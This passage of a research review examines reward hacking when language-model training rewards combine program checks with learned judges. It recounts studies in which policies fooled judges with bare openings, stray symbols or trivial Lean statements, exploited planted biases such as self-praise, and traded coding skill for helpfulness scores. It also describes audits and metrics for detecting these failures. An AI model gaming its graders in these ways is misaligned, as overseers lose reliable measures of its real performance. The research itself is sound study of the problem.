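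The difference arose because the model included "Certainly" by opening with it and then doing the sum as before, but included "python" by writing code and making up the output. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have received from a correct checker. They then tested many three-token triggers and found that the outcome depended on how common the trigger was at the start and on the sign of its conditional advantage.

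| Trigger at the start | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger spreads, and accuracy levels off too low | The trigger fades and does no harm |

This helps explain the results from CHERRL. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so it spread more slowly but did more damage once it became established.

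Egashira and colleagues also give a case in which a smaller error did more harm. One faulty checker accepted any number within a certain distance of the right answer, above or below. Another accepted such numbers on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start. Training against the second checker gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Both checkers were programs, so none of this requires a learned judge. Egashira and colleagues name rubric rewards as a setting still to be tested.

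The idea that training finds the weakest judged term therefore needs refining. The first weakness it exploits is usually one that the policy already shows fairly often, that the judge often rewards, and that is easy to repeat. A rarer weakness that the judge rewards more often may take over later. This also fits the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, where the policy already wrote answers that touched on many points and the judge gave too much credit for this.

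### What would settle the matter

Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included a hard-checked term, so their results can't show optimization shifting from tests to a judge. They do show that policies exploit judges, and CHERRL also shows a policy optimizing one judged term while another stagnates or falls. CHERRL's clean score could still vary within groups throughout the run, whereas a test suite that every output in a group passes contributes nothing to the advantage.

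An experiment that could separate the three views would train a coding model on a reward with both a test suite and a judge's score for the explanation. Its designers would plant one loophole in the tests and another in the judge. Using the method of Lyu and colleagues, they could fine-tune the model so that it stumbled on both loopholes equally often and each one paid equally well. They would then vary three things:

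- how often the model passes the tests honestly at the start, so that the tests are constant in few groups in some runs and in most groups in others;
- which of the two loopholes the policy produces more often;
- whether there are any planted loopholes at all.

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Effort shifts to the weakest judged term | With evenly matched loopholes, the policy exploits the judge, and does so sooner when most groups already pass every test |
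| The easiest term wins, learned or not | The policy exploits whichever loophole it produces more often, whether it is in the tests or the judge |
| The damage falls on unmeasured qualities | Without any planted loopholes, qualities outside the reward, such as the security of the code, still get worse |

Stronger judges would have to score the explanations twice, once with the same criteria to reveal false credit and once without any criteria to reveal what the reward omits. The runs without planted loopholes would also need a carefully audited test suite and a strong judge, since natural flaws in either could produce the same decline. Each condition would need several runs, because a difference in timing between single runs could be luck. With small models, this would take a manageable amount of compute. Lyu and colleagues completed 46 training runs, plus audits and pilot tests, in about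 242 GPU-hours.

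## Evidence from rewards that mix checkers with learned judges

When a reward combines a program check with a learned judge, how much a policy can gain by fooling the judge depends on how the two are combined. If approval from either one earns the full reward, a policy that fools the judge no longer needs to pass the program check, but if both must approve, fooling the judge alone earns nothing. Researchers have trained models under both arrangements and several others, and optimization shifted most clearly from the program-checked term to the judged one when either approval was enough.

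### A judge with nothing beside it

The most extreme collapse came from a reward with no term scored by a hard checker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer, and its yes or no was the whole reward. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, the trained model's entire response was "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and its remaining responses were similar openings. The judge still marked about 90% of the responses as correct.

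Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses that contained no answer, including a blank space, a colon, and the word "Solution" in four languages. The general-purpose judges had instructions to answer no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human graders on ordinary answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

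| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one question set | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, plus bare openings marked wrong | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

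Qwen2.5-72B agreed with humans more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it accepted five times as many empty responses. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat strange ones. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to exploit.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Removing the question from the prompt makes this harder, and it cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on grade-school math from 87.6% to zero. But on broader reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so their explanation can't be complete. Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the average rate to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

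The last row of the table shows the repaired judge, which Zhao and colleagues made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong. Most of the improvement came from the graded answers, since a judge trained on those alone accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses. They tested the repaired judge on fixed responses and didn't train a policy against it, so it may have weaknesses that would appear only during such training.

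This run shows only that a policy can fool a judge. A program that checked for a final answer would have favored full solutions over bare openings, but the experiment doesn't show whether such a check would have prevented the collapse.

### Correct answers that programs reject

Program checks avoid this problem in mathematics, but they also make mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used answer-checking programs on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The answers the programs accepted were almost always correct, but the programs also rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the reference answer was π/4.

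Averaged over four sets of math problems, the simplest program recognized 86% of correct answers, and the other two recognized 92% and 93%. The programs missed more correct answers on harder problems and with stronger models, whose answers take more varied forms. The program that Huang, Zeng and colleagues used for training recognized only 47% of correct answers on a collection that also covers subjects such as physics and finance.

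These misses affect training because the policy loses reward for correct work. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues added a judge to catch them, the trained model's average score on six math benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. They trained on DeepScaleR, a problem set that programs can check relatively easily because many of its answers are plain numbers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compares training with a program to training with a judge, and reports that a strong judge becomes highly important when answers are harder to verify.

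### A judge that can overrule the program

Huang, Zeng and colleagues combined the two checks by sending the judge only those answers that the program had rejected. With each check returning 1 or 0, the reward is

R = max(program, judge)

The judge can add reward that the program withheld, but it can't take any away.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tried three judges of 1.5 billion parameters each. One was an ordinary reasoning model, and another was general-verifier, a published model trained to check answers. They made the third by fine-tuning the ordinary model on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. Among answers that the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge recognized from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

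The table gives the best score from each run. The first two columns are averages over math benchmarks, and the third is GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Checker during training | DeepScaleR problems | Skywork-OR1 problems | General science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Program alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Program, then ordinary model | 57.3 | | |
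| Program, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Program, then fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the ordinary model but gave worse results. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the training score surged, while a reference score from GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. The same divergence appeared after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 steps on the science questions, so it wasn't limited to one run.

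This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing optimization shift from a program-checked term to a judged one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues don't report how much of the reward came from each checker, but their other results leave little doubt that the judge's share grew. The program recognized about 94% of correct answers on DeepScaleR, so a steep fall in correct answers must have meant that it passed fewer of them. The training score rose anyway, and only the judge could have caused that increase. Logging which checker granted each reward would have confirmed this directly, with almost no extra work.

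However, the two checks measured the same quality, and either could earn the full reward. The policy therefore lost no reward by abandoning the program's check, but under a weighted sum of test results and clarity it would lose the reward for passing tests. The hard-checked score also fell, whereas the first view predicts that it would stay level.

The mechanism matches the first view's account of groups where every output fails the hard checks. If all eight attempts at a difficult problem are wrong and the judge accepts one that consists of "{", the update reinforces only that attempt.

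### Why one judge failed and others held

Huang, Zeng and colleagues also used 471 problems to measure how often each judge accepted nonsense. They tested the three judges above and xVerify-3B, a published judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning.

| Judge | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 23.6% | 20.8% | No |
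| Fine-tuned judge | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
| General-verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | No |

The ordinary model accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned judge did, yet the policy never exploited this flaw. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to discover it. Alternatively, exploiting the flaw might have increased the reward only slightly. A response that the judge accepts 30% of the time beats an honest attempt only on problems that the policy solves less than 30% of the time, so small differences between judges could determine whether an exploit spreads. They trained with the ordinary model on only one set of problems, and that model might also have failed there in a longer run.

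The fine-tuning may not be the only relevant difference between the two judges. In the accuracy tests, the fine-tuned judge saw the question and the ordinary model didn't. Zhao and colleagues found that showing judges the question makes them easier to fool. But general-verifier and xVerify-3B also saw the question, and neither failed in training.

With xVerify-3B as the judge, the gap between the training score and the reference score never exceeded 0.004. Huang, Zeng and colleagues recommend judges of this kind because they don't write out reasoning that a misleading answer could influence. But omitting the reasoning doesn't by itself make a judge reliable. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B also answered only yes or no, and it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses.

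### A compiler and a judge that must both approve

A translation of a mathematical statement into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, can fail to compile, or it can compile but state a different theorem. The compiler catches only the first failure, so researchers also use a learned judge to compare the translation's meaning with the original's.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained models to translate theorem statements without their proofs. The reward was 1 if the translation compiled and the judge found it faithful, and 0 otherwise. They also trained one model with only the compiler and another with only the judge, then tested all three on undergraduate problems from the ProofNet benchmark.

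| Reward | Compiles | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% |
| Both required | 35.58% | 57.14% |

The compiler-only model learned to write the same trivial statement whatever the problem. Given a theorem about complex functions, it produced only "False", which is a valid Lean statement. The judge-only model copied sentences from the original problem into its output. Neither model produced any translation that passed both checks. Training with both checks required raised the pass rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4.0% to 26.2%.

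These results support the view that optimization favors whichever term is easiest to satisfy, whether or not that term is learned. The policy satisfied the compiler, a hard-checked term, more completely than it satisfied the judge. In the judge-only result, the reward didn't require the output to be Lean. The judge wasn't really fooled, since a copied sentence does have the same meaning as the original.

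To find out whether the policy trained on both checks was exploiting the judge, Huang, Jin and colleagues manually reviewed 100 of its compiled translations and 100 from RAutoformalizer, an existing system without this training. A language model accepted 50.4% of the policy's translations, while human reviewers accepted 38.8%. For RAutoformalizer, the figures were 37.4% and 25.0%. The language model's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so the researchers see no evidence of reward hacking.

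The language model in this review was Qwen2.5-7B, while the training judge was DeepSeek-V3, so Qwen's scores wouldn't have revealed whether the policy had learned phrasings that only DeepSeek-V3 overrates. The human scores are better evidence that the translations were good, although the two systems differ in more than their training reward.

Huang, Jin and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker judge that accepted about 20% of deliberately wrong translations of ProofNet problems, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3. The next table gives results on a different set of undergraduate problems, with Qwen2.5-7B grading faithfulness for both models.

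| Training judge | Compiles | Compiles and is faithful | Faithful share of those that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6% | 9.6% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 11.7% | 41% |

Training with the weaker judge produced a higher compile rate and a lower faithful share. Even that share is probably too high, because the judge used in training also graded the results. A lenient judge may let the policy write simpler statements that compile more easily but lose part of the meaning. If so, the judge's weakness raised the compile rate, and someone who looked for the problem in the term that rose would have examined the compiler instead of the judge.

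A similar pattern appears without any training. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) evaluates eight systems that translate mathematics into Lean, including an agent that uses compiler feedback. Of the agent's translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% both compiled and were faithful. Based on human labels, most of this gap comes from real translation errors. Compiler feedback improved both rates, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled were unfaithful.

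### A helpfulness reward held back until late in training

DeepSeek-AI limited its use of a learned reward after seeing a policy exploit it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained its R1 reasoning model. Programs scored math, coding and logic problems, while reward models scored general requests for helpfulness and safety. A program also computed a reward for reasoning in the target language, because earlier models had mixed languages.

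DeepSeek-AI trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, with preferred and rejected responses of similar length so that the model wouldn't learn to favor long answers. Even so, a training curve in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declines. DeepSeek-AI therefore used general requests and the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

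The curve may not show a shift from a hard-checked term to a judged one, although it looks like one. In R1's final stage, the programs and the reward models scored different prompts. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so when all the responses to a coding problem get the same test result, the judge's scores can't determine which ones are reinforced. Training on general requests can still harm coding, because both kinds of prompt update the same parameters.

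The curve also has no reference score for helpfulness. DeepSeek-AI calls the result reward hacking, but a policy that became more helpful but worse at coding would produce the same two lines. To distinguish these cases, a separate judge or human raters would have to score the same responses. The evidence supports the narrower claim that optimizing a learned reward for too long can damage an ability that the reward doesn't measure.

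Program-computed terms can also have side effects. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language term kept the reasoning in one language and left math scores about the same, but it slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek-AI accepted the lower coding scores because people find the reasoning easier to read.

### Instructions split between code and a judge

Mixed rewards suit instruction following because one request often contains both hard constraints, such as a word limit, and soft constraints, such as a formal tone. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) and several other works use code to check the hard constraints and a judge to evaluate the soft ones.

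Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, averaged the two:

R = (code + judge) / 2

The code term is 1 if the response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. The judged term is scored the same way on soft constraints. Peng and colleagues chose this division after testing how often each kind of check picked the response that followed the instructions better from a pair. When the worse response had broken only hard constraints, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and the judge 31.5%. When it had broken only soft constraints, code picked correctly 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%.

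They trained two models with GRPO on about 22,000 instructions averaging 6.2 constraints each. The table gives the results for one of the models, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT.

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Constraints that a program can check | 68.4 | 84.5 |
| FollowBench | A broad range of constraints | 62.0 | 68.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General requests, scored by a judge | 7.9 | 22.0 |
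| GSM8K | Grade-school math | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 36.4 | 36.0 |

Training with this mixed reward caused no visible trouble. The program-checked skill improved greatly, and general abilities held steady or improved. The other model's results were similar, apart from small losses on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on a set of competition math problems. Training with only the code or only the judge gave notably worse results, so both terms contributed. Peng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to replace the original 32-billion-parameter one, and it worked about as well.

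One likely reason is that the policy could still earn much more reward without exploiting the judge. Before training, it solved over 20 percentage points more IFEval prompts in at least one of 64 attempts than in a single attempt. The hard-checked term therefore varied within many groups, which limited the judge's influence on the updates. The judged term also gave no partial credit, so a policy couldn't raise it by satisfying one soft constraint at a time.

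The benchmark scores don't rule out false credit from the judge, because they don't measure whether stronger judges would agree with its verdicts on the same responses. The prompts don't prevent it either, since they come from VerInstruct, the collection on which policies later exploited three of the four biases planted in the CHERRL experiments.

A policy can also exploit the hard constraints, for example by meeting a word limit or including a required keyword without doing what the user wanted. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses a reward built on verifiable constraints and adds IntentCheck, which enforces the intent behind the instruction. It also uses "tripwires", diagnostics that detect hacking without contributing to the reward. Because the policy gets no reward for avoiding a tripwire, training doesn't directly teach it to do so.

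### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests the usual form of the claim, in which a designer adds a judged term for one quality to a sound program check for another. Huang, Zeng and colleagues used two checks for the same quality. Huang, Jin and colleagues required both checks to pass, and DeepSeek-AI used program checks and judges on different prompts. Peng and colleagues averaged scores for different qualities, but they lacked a reference score for the judged term throughout training, which a test of the claim also needs.

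The experiment with planted loopholes would distinguish between the three views. A simpler comparison would measure the harm from an ordinary weak judge. It would start four training runs from the same coding model, with the same prompts and tests. One run would use only the tests as its reward. The other three would add a term for the clarity of the explanation, with the same weight but a different judge in each run.

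| Run | Judge for clarity | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | How test scores develop without a second goal |
| 2 | Strong | The cost of asking for clarity at all |
| 3 | Weak | The effect of the judge's errors |
| 4 | Strong, with verdicts flipped at random to match the weak judge's error rates | The effect of errors that the policy can't learn to trigger |

Without run 2, the researchers couldn't tell whether a drop in test scores came from a flawed judge or just from pursuing two goals. Run 4 is needed because a weak judge is also noisy. At every checkpoint, the researchers would record the test score, the judge's clarity score, a reference score for clarity, and the share of groups in which every output passes the tests.

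If optimization shifts to the weakest judged term, the gap between the two clarity scores in run 3 should widen fastest once most groups pass every test, and run 4 should show no such widening. If the gap in run 3 is already wide while test results still vary within most groups, the policy is exploiting the judge because the judge is easy to exploit, and the test-based term doesn't need to level off first.

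## Whether the rule structure hides the shift or reveals it

A composite reward lets a designer log each term separately. For example, a coding assistant might have four equally weighted terms, two scored by programs and two by a judge. The numbers in this log are invented.

| Term | Scored by | Start of training | End of training | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | Program | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.020 |
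| Passes tests | Program | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| Explains the fix | Judge | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.100 |
| States limits | Judge | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.150 |

The total shows only that the reward rose by 0.15. The separate terms show that two-thirds of the rise came from "explains the fix" and almost none from the tests. But the assistant could have produced this log either by learning to explain its fixes or by learning a style of writing that the judge mistakes for an explanation.

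Suppose stronger judges re-grade the same outputs on "explains the fix", and the score they give rises from 0.38 to 0.45. The real gain is 0.07, so 0.33 of the 0.40 rise is unearned. If the total uses the stronger judges' scores for this term, it rises by less than 0.07 instead of 0.15. "States limits" would need its own audit, because its smaller rise could be unearned too.

By the end of training, the judge accepts 80 of every 100 explanations and the stronger judges accept 45, so at least 35 of the 80 acceptances (44%) are false credit. At the start, the minimum was 2 of 40 (5%). The true rates could be higher because the judge may also have rejected some good explanations, which would offset some of its wrong acceptances in the averages. An audit that re-grades 100 accepted explanations from each checkpoint would be enough to distinguish 44% from 5%, since the standard error on a 44%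 rate would be about 5 points.

### What a designer can do with separate terms

Mahmoud and colleagues describe rubrics as more interpretable and controllable than a single overall rating, because people can read the criteria. In the example, a designer who suspects a problem with "explains the fix" can re-grade that criterion alone. If re-grading confirms the problem, the designer can change the judge for that term, or replace the criterion with a more specific one such as "names the line that caused the bug", without changing the other three terms.

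Separate criteria are also needed to locate false credit. If the training judge gave one overall rating, comparing it with stronger judges' ratings could show that it was too high, but not which claim or omission the training judge had wrongly rewarded. The exploitation rate that Mahmoud and colleagues tracked depends on having a mark for each criterion.

A designer who logs every output's marks can check, without an audit, whether the judge's influence grows as the hard checks become unanimous. GRPO responds to the marks the judge gave, whether or not they were right, so the designer can use the logged marks and the formula given earlier to calculate each term's effective weight within each group of outputs.

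The average test score doesn't show how often the tests influence updates. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the outputs in every group pass, in which case the tests influence every update. It could also mean that all outputs pass in half the groups and all fail in the rest, in which case the tests influence none.

### Whether narrow rules make a judge harder to fool

Judged terms would need less auditing if judges rarely made mistakes on narrow questions. Wang and Xiong (2025) argue in *AutoRule* that judges rarely make mistakes on yes-or-no rules. They gave a reasoning model 256 pairs of responses with the preferred response marked, and had it justify each preference. The model then extracted rules from its reasoning and merged the duplicates. One rule is that an assistant should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

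During training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, judged whether each response satisfied each rule. The reward was the share of rules satisfied plus the score from an ordinary learned reward model. Wang and Xiong reason that deciding whether a response satisfies a rule is simpler than giving it a fine-grained quality score, so the judge should make fewer errors for the policy to exploit.

*AutoRule* tested this by training for two passes over the data and comparing its method with three versions of GRPO that used only the reward model. The score for every rule rose. After step 52, the win rate on prompts like those in training fell for plain GRPO and for a version with a length penalty, but it stayed high for *AutoRule*. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of general requests, *AutoRule* finished about 5 percentage points ahead. Each win rate came from 128 prompts, so its standard error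 was roughly 3 to 4 points.

These results don't show that the yes-or-no format was responsible. The third version of GRPO, tuned to control length, also kept its win rate on prompts like those in training, without any rules. *AutoRule*'s judge was also told to accept a response only if it was concise and satisfied the rule. In two further runs, Wang and Xiong varied this instruction and the scaling of the rule score. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 21.6% to 16.5% in one run and 14.5% in the other, about the same as the 15.1% to 16.8% achieved without rules. A direct test would use the same rules and judge, with yes-or-no verdicts in one run and graded scores in another.

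Wang and Xiong also checked the judge's consistency by having it grade each of 36 responses 100 times with random sampling. On average, about 83% of the verdicts on a response agreed with the majority. They take this as a sign of reliability, but a judge can also make the same mistake consistently. If a stock phrase fooled the judge every time, the judge would be 100% consistent on responses containing that phrase, and the policy could reliably earn reward by using it.

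Evidence from other judges also counts against a strong version of the claim. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak judge that answered only yes-or-no questions, and the policy still exploited it. The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one of two requirements. Some of *AutoRule*'s rules allow the same mistake. One requires both a logical flow between concepts and the preservation of essential content, and the added conciseness condition gives every rule a second requirement. Splitting such rules would address this mistake, which made up only about a third of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified.

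### A 1 from a judge and a 1 from a compiler

The rule structure can hide the shift because a score of 1 from a judge looks the same in the log as a 1 from a compiler and counts equally in the reward. Neither the list of rules nor the recorded scores show how often each check is wrong.

Even a known error rate isn't enough to interpret a single mark. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a robot in an office divided into 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The robot's coffee sensor detects the machine 99% of the time when it is there, and correctly stays off 99% of the time when it isn't. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that a detection is correct is

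(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of the detections are false because the robot is rarely next to a coffee machine. When the sensor stays off, the probability that a machine is present is 0.0002. A log of the sensor's output would contain 1s and 0s, with no sign that the 0s are far more reliable than the 1s. The same applies to a judged criterion that few outputs meet.

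### Formal specifications with learned labels

Parac and colleagues work on *reward machines*, which describe a task as a set of stages. The agent moves from one stage to the next when a proposition such as "the drawer is closed" becomes true, and it receives a reward for some of these moves. A *labelling function* determines which propositions are true at each step. Other researchers write tasks in *temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions such as "pick up the box, then deliver it".

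Both make a task's structure explicit enough for a program to prove properties of it, for instance that a robot can't receive the final reward until both locks are engaged. But the proof assumes that the labels are correct. If the labelling function marks an open lock as engaged, the robot is rewarded for an unfinished task, even though the proof is valid.

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, criticize earlier work for treating the labelling function as a black box, which they say is prone to errors and "undermines the interpretability of the logical formulas". Their solution is to write the test itself into the specification. For a warehouse robot at position (x, y), the condition for having reached an object at (x₀, y₀) becomes

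(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r²

where r is the permitted distance. The specification can also require the right object ID and a weight below 10, and a general-purpose solver checks all the conditions. Anyone reading it can see exactly what the robot has to do. This works because the robot's position and the object's ID and weight are available as data. No comparable formula exists for whether an explanation is clear, so a designer who wants to reward clarity still needs a judge.

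In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured what happens when a learned model supplies the labels that determine the reward. A vision-language model judged from images which propositions were true. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and then re-engage both locks. The training runs all used the same reward machine but differed in how they treated the labels.

| Treatment of the labels | Share of attempts that succeeded |
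|---|---|
| Trust every label | 0.16 |
| Track the probability of each stage, ignoring constraints between labels | 0.13 |
| Track the probability of each stage, using constraints between labels | 0.53 |
| Replace the model's labels with correct ones | 0.97 |

These are averages over five runs. The reward machine was correct throughout, so a reviewer who read only the specification could not have predicted the difference between 0.16 and 0.97. The vision-language model was least reliable at recognizing a closed drawer and a closed window, and this was the only task that required recognizing both. On a task that required putting a cube in a drawer, the success rate was 0.84 when every label was trusted and 0.86 when the labels were correct.

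Even rare label errors can greatly reduce success when a task depends on many labels. In a simple grid world, flipping 2% of the labels at random cut the success rate of agents that trusted them from 99% to 55% on one task and from 95% to 70% on another. If each label has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the probability that 50 labels are all correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

In the method that raised success to 0.53, Parac and Ardon first compared the model's labels with correct labels on a set of recorded attempts to estimate how often each label was a true or false positive. This comparison is a second check on the learned terms. They also used constraints between labels. For example, a locked drawer can't be opened, so the method discounts a "drawer open" label if the drawer was still locked.

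Constraints between the terms of a composite reward can reveal some errors by exposing contradictions. For example, if an explanation credits a fix to a function that the code change never touched, a program can flag it even if the judge marks "explains the fix" as met. But a well-worded false explanation that contradicts nothing would still go undetected.

The experiments also give some support for breaking a task into narrow questions. When the same vision-language model judged only whether the whole task was complete, the resulting policies did worse on all 12 tasks, with success of 0.09 on the drawer-and-window task. However, narrower questions didn't clearly make the model more accurate. In a separate test, Parac and Ardon had the model estimate progress toward reaching "a red object or a triangle". Splitting this goal into two questions raised the correlation between estimated progress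 and the actual order of events only from 0.93 to 0.94. For "a triangle, then a circle", splitting the attempt after the first goal raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.99. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping track of what the agent has already done, which matters less when a judge grades one complete answer.

In the robot-arm experiments, the policy learned from already labeled recordings, so it couldn't search for new scenes that would fool the vision-language model. A language model trained with GRPO generates new outputs throughout training and can shift toward outputs the judge misgrades. A similar initial error rate could therefore do more damage there.

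### What counts as a second reading

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why asking the same model again may not help. In one example, a robot earns a reward for digging up gold and taking it to a depot, but it can't reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. An agent that trusted its labels often went to a nearby cell it rated 60% likely to contain gold, dug up pyrite, and went straight to the depot.

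Another agent tracked probabilities but treated every dig as independent evidence. It started with a 30% belief that a cell contained gold. After two digs in that cell its belief was 51%, and after k digs it was 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which reaches 97% at ten digs. The real probability was still 30%, because digging there again added no new information. Repeated verdicts from one judge can have the same problem. A majority vote can remove random errors, but not an error that the judge makes every time.

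The true reward in these experiments always came from correct labels, and the noisy labels affected only the agent's estimate of which stage it had reached. Li and colleagues prove that in this setup the choice of label model doesn't change which policy is best. Their proof doesn't cover a judged term in a composite reward, where the judge's verdict is itself the reward, so the highest-scoring policy may be one that exploits the judge.

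A second reading also becomes outdated as the policy changes. Return to the invented log, and suppose the judge accepts every explanation that the stronger judges accept. At the start, it also accepts 2 of the 62 explanations that they reject, a false-acceptance rate of 3.2%. A designer could use this rate to correct the judge's later scores:

corrected score = (judge's score − false-acceptance rate) / (1 − false-acceptance rate)

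At the end of training, the formula gives (0.80 − 0.032) / (1 − 0.032), or about 0.79, but the stronger judges' score is 0.45. The correction fails because the false-acceptance rate has risen from 3.2% to 64% (35 out of 55). Auditing the judge only before training would have made the judge's final score look trustworthy.

### A measure from the policy's own probabilities

Repeated audits with leading models are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy normally sees only the prompt, and their *self-internalization gap* measures how much its answers change when it also sees the rubric. If the policy has learned the rubric's criteria in training, seeing the rubric should change its answers less.

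They calculated the gap at successive checkpoints as follows:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample 10 answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Have the same policy calculate the log-probability of each answer with the rubric in view, and divide by the number of tokens.
3. Repeat the calculation for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the result with the rubric from the result without it, and average over all the answers.

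gap = average of (log-probability per token without rubric − log-probability per token with rubric)

The gap is zero or negative on average, because the policy generated the answers with the rubric in its prompt and so tends to assign them higher probability when the rubric is there. Suppose an answer has an average log-probability of −0.60 with the rubric and −0.75 without it, for a gap of −0.15. If the figures at a later checkpoint are −0.60 and −0.65, the gap has narrowed to −0.05, and the policy without the rubric now behaves more like the policy with it. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence between the policy's answers with and without the rubric.

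In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the reference score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, both the gap and the reference score peaked partway through training. A researcher watching only the training score would have had no reason to stop there. With the strong judges, the gap kept narrowing until the end. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern with larger policies, and they ruled out answer length as the explanation.

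A high correlation over a whole run can arise partly because both measures improve early. The timing of the peaks is more useful for deciding when to stop. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, a fairly wide margin in runs of about 450 steps. Under the weak judges, the gap would still have been a better guide than the training score.

The gap uses the text of the rubric but not the judge's verdicts, which may be why false credit doesn't distort it. It has no separate value for each criterion, so it can't show which judged term is at fault. It also doesn't measure qualities that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

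### Dating the shift from outputs and total scores

Wang and colleagues used CHERRL, their environment with planted judge biases, to test whether an automated investigator could find reward hacking without separate scores for each term. They built a language-model agent that could read the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores from every training step. They withheld the clean score, the bonus for the planted bias and any record of when hacking began.

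The agent compared outputs from early and late in training, guessed what shortcut the policy had learned, and measured how often the shortcut appeared at different steps. It then narrowed the search to the period when the shortcut became common. The agent could write its own analysis programs and had a tool for judging outputs again.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues also tested a fixed monitor that read the policy's reasoning and final answers in three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It read one step at a time and could not investigate further. Both systems ran on Qwen3.5-plus.

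| Run | Reference onset step | Agent's estimate | Monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
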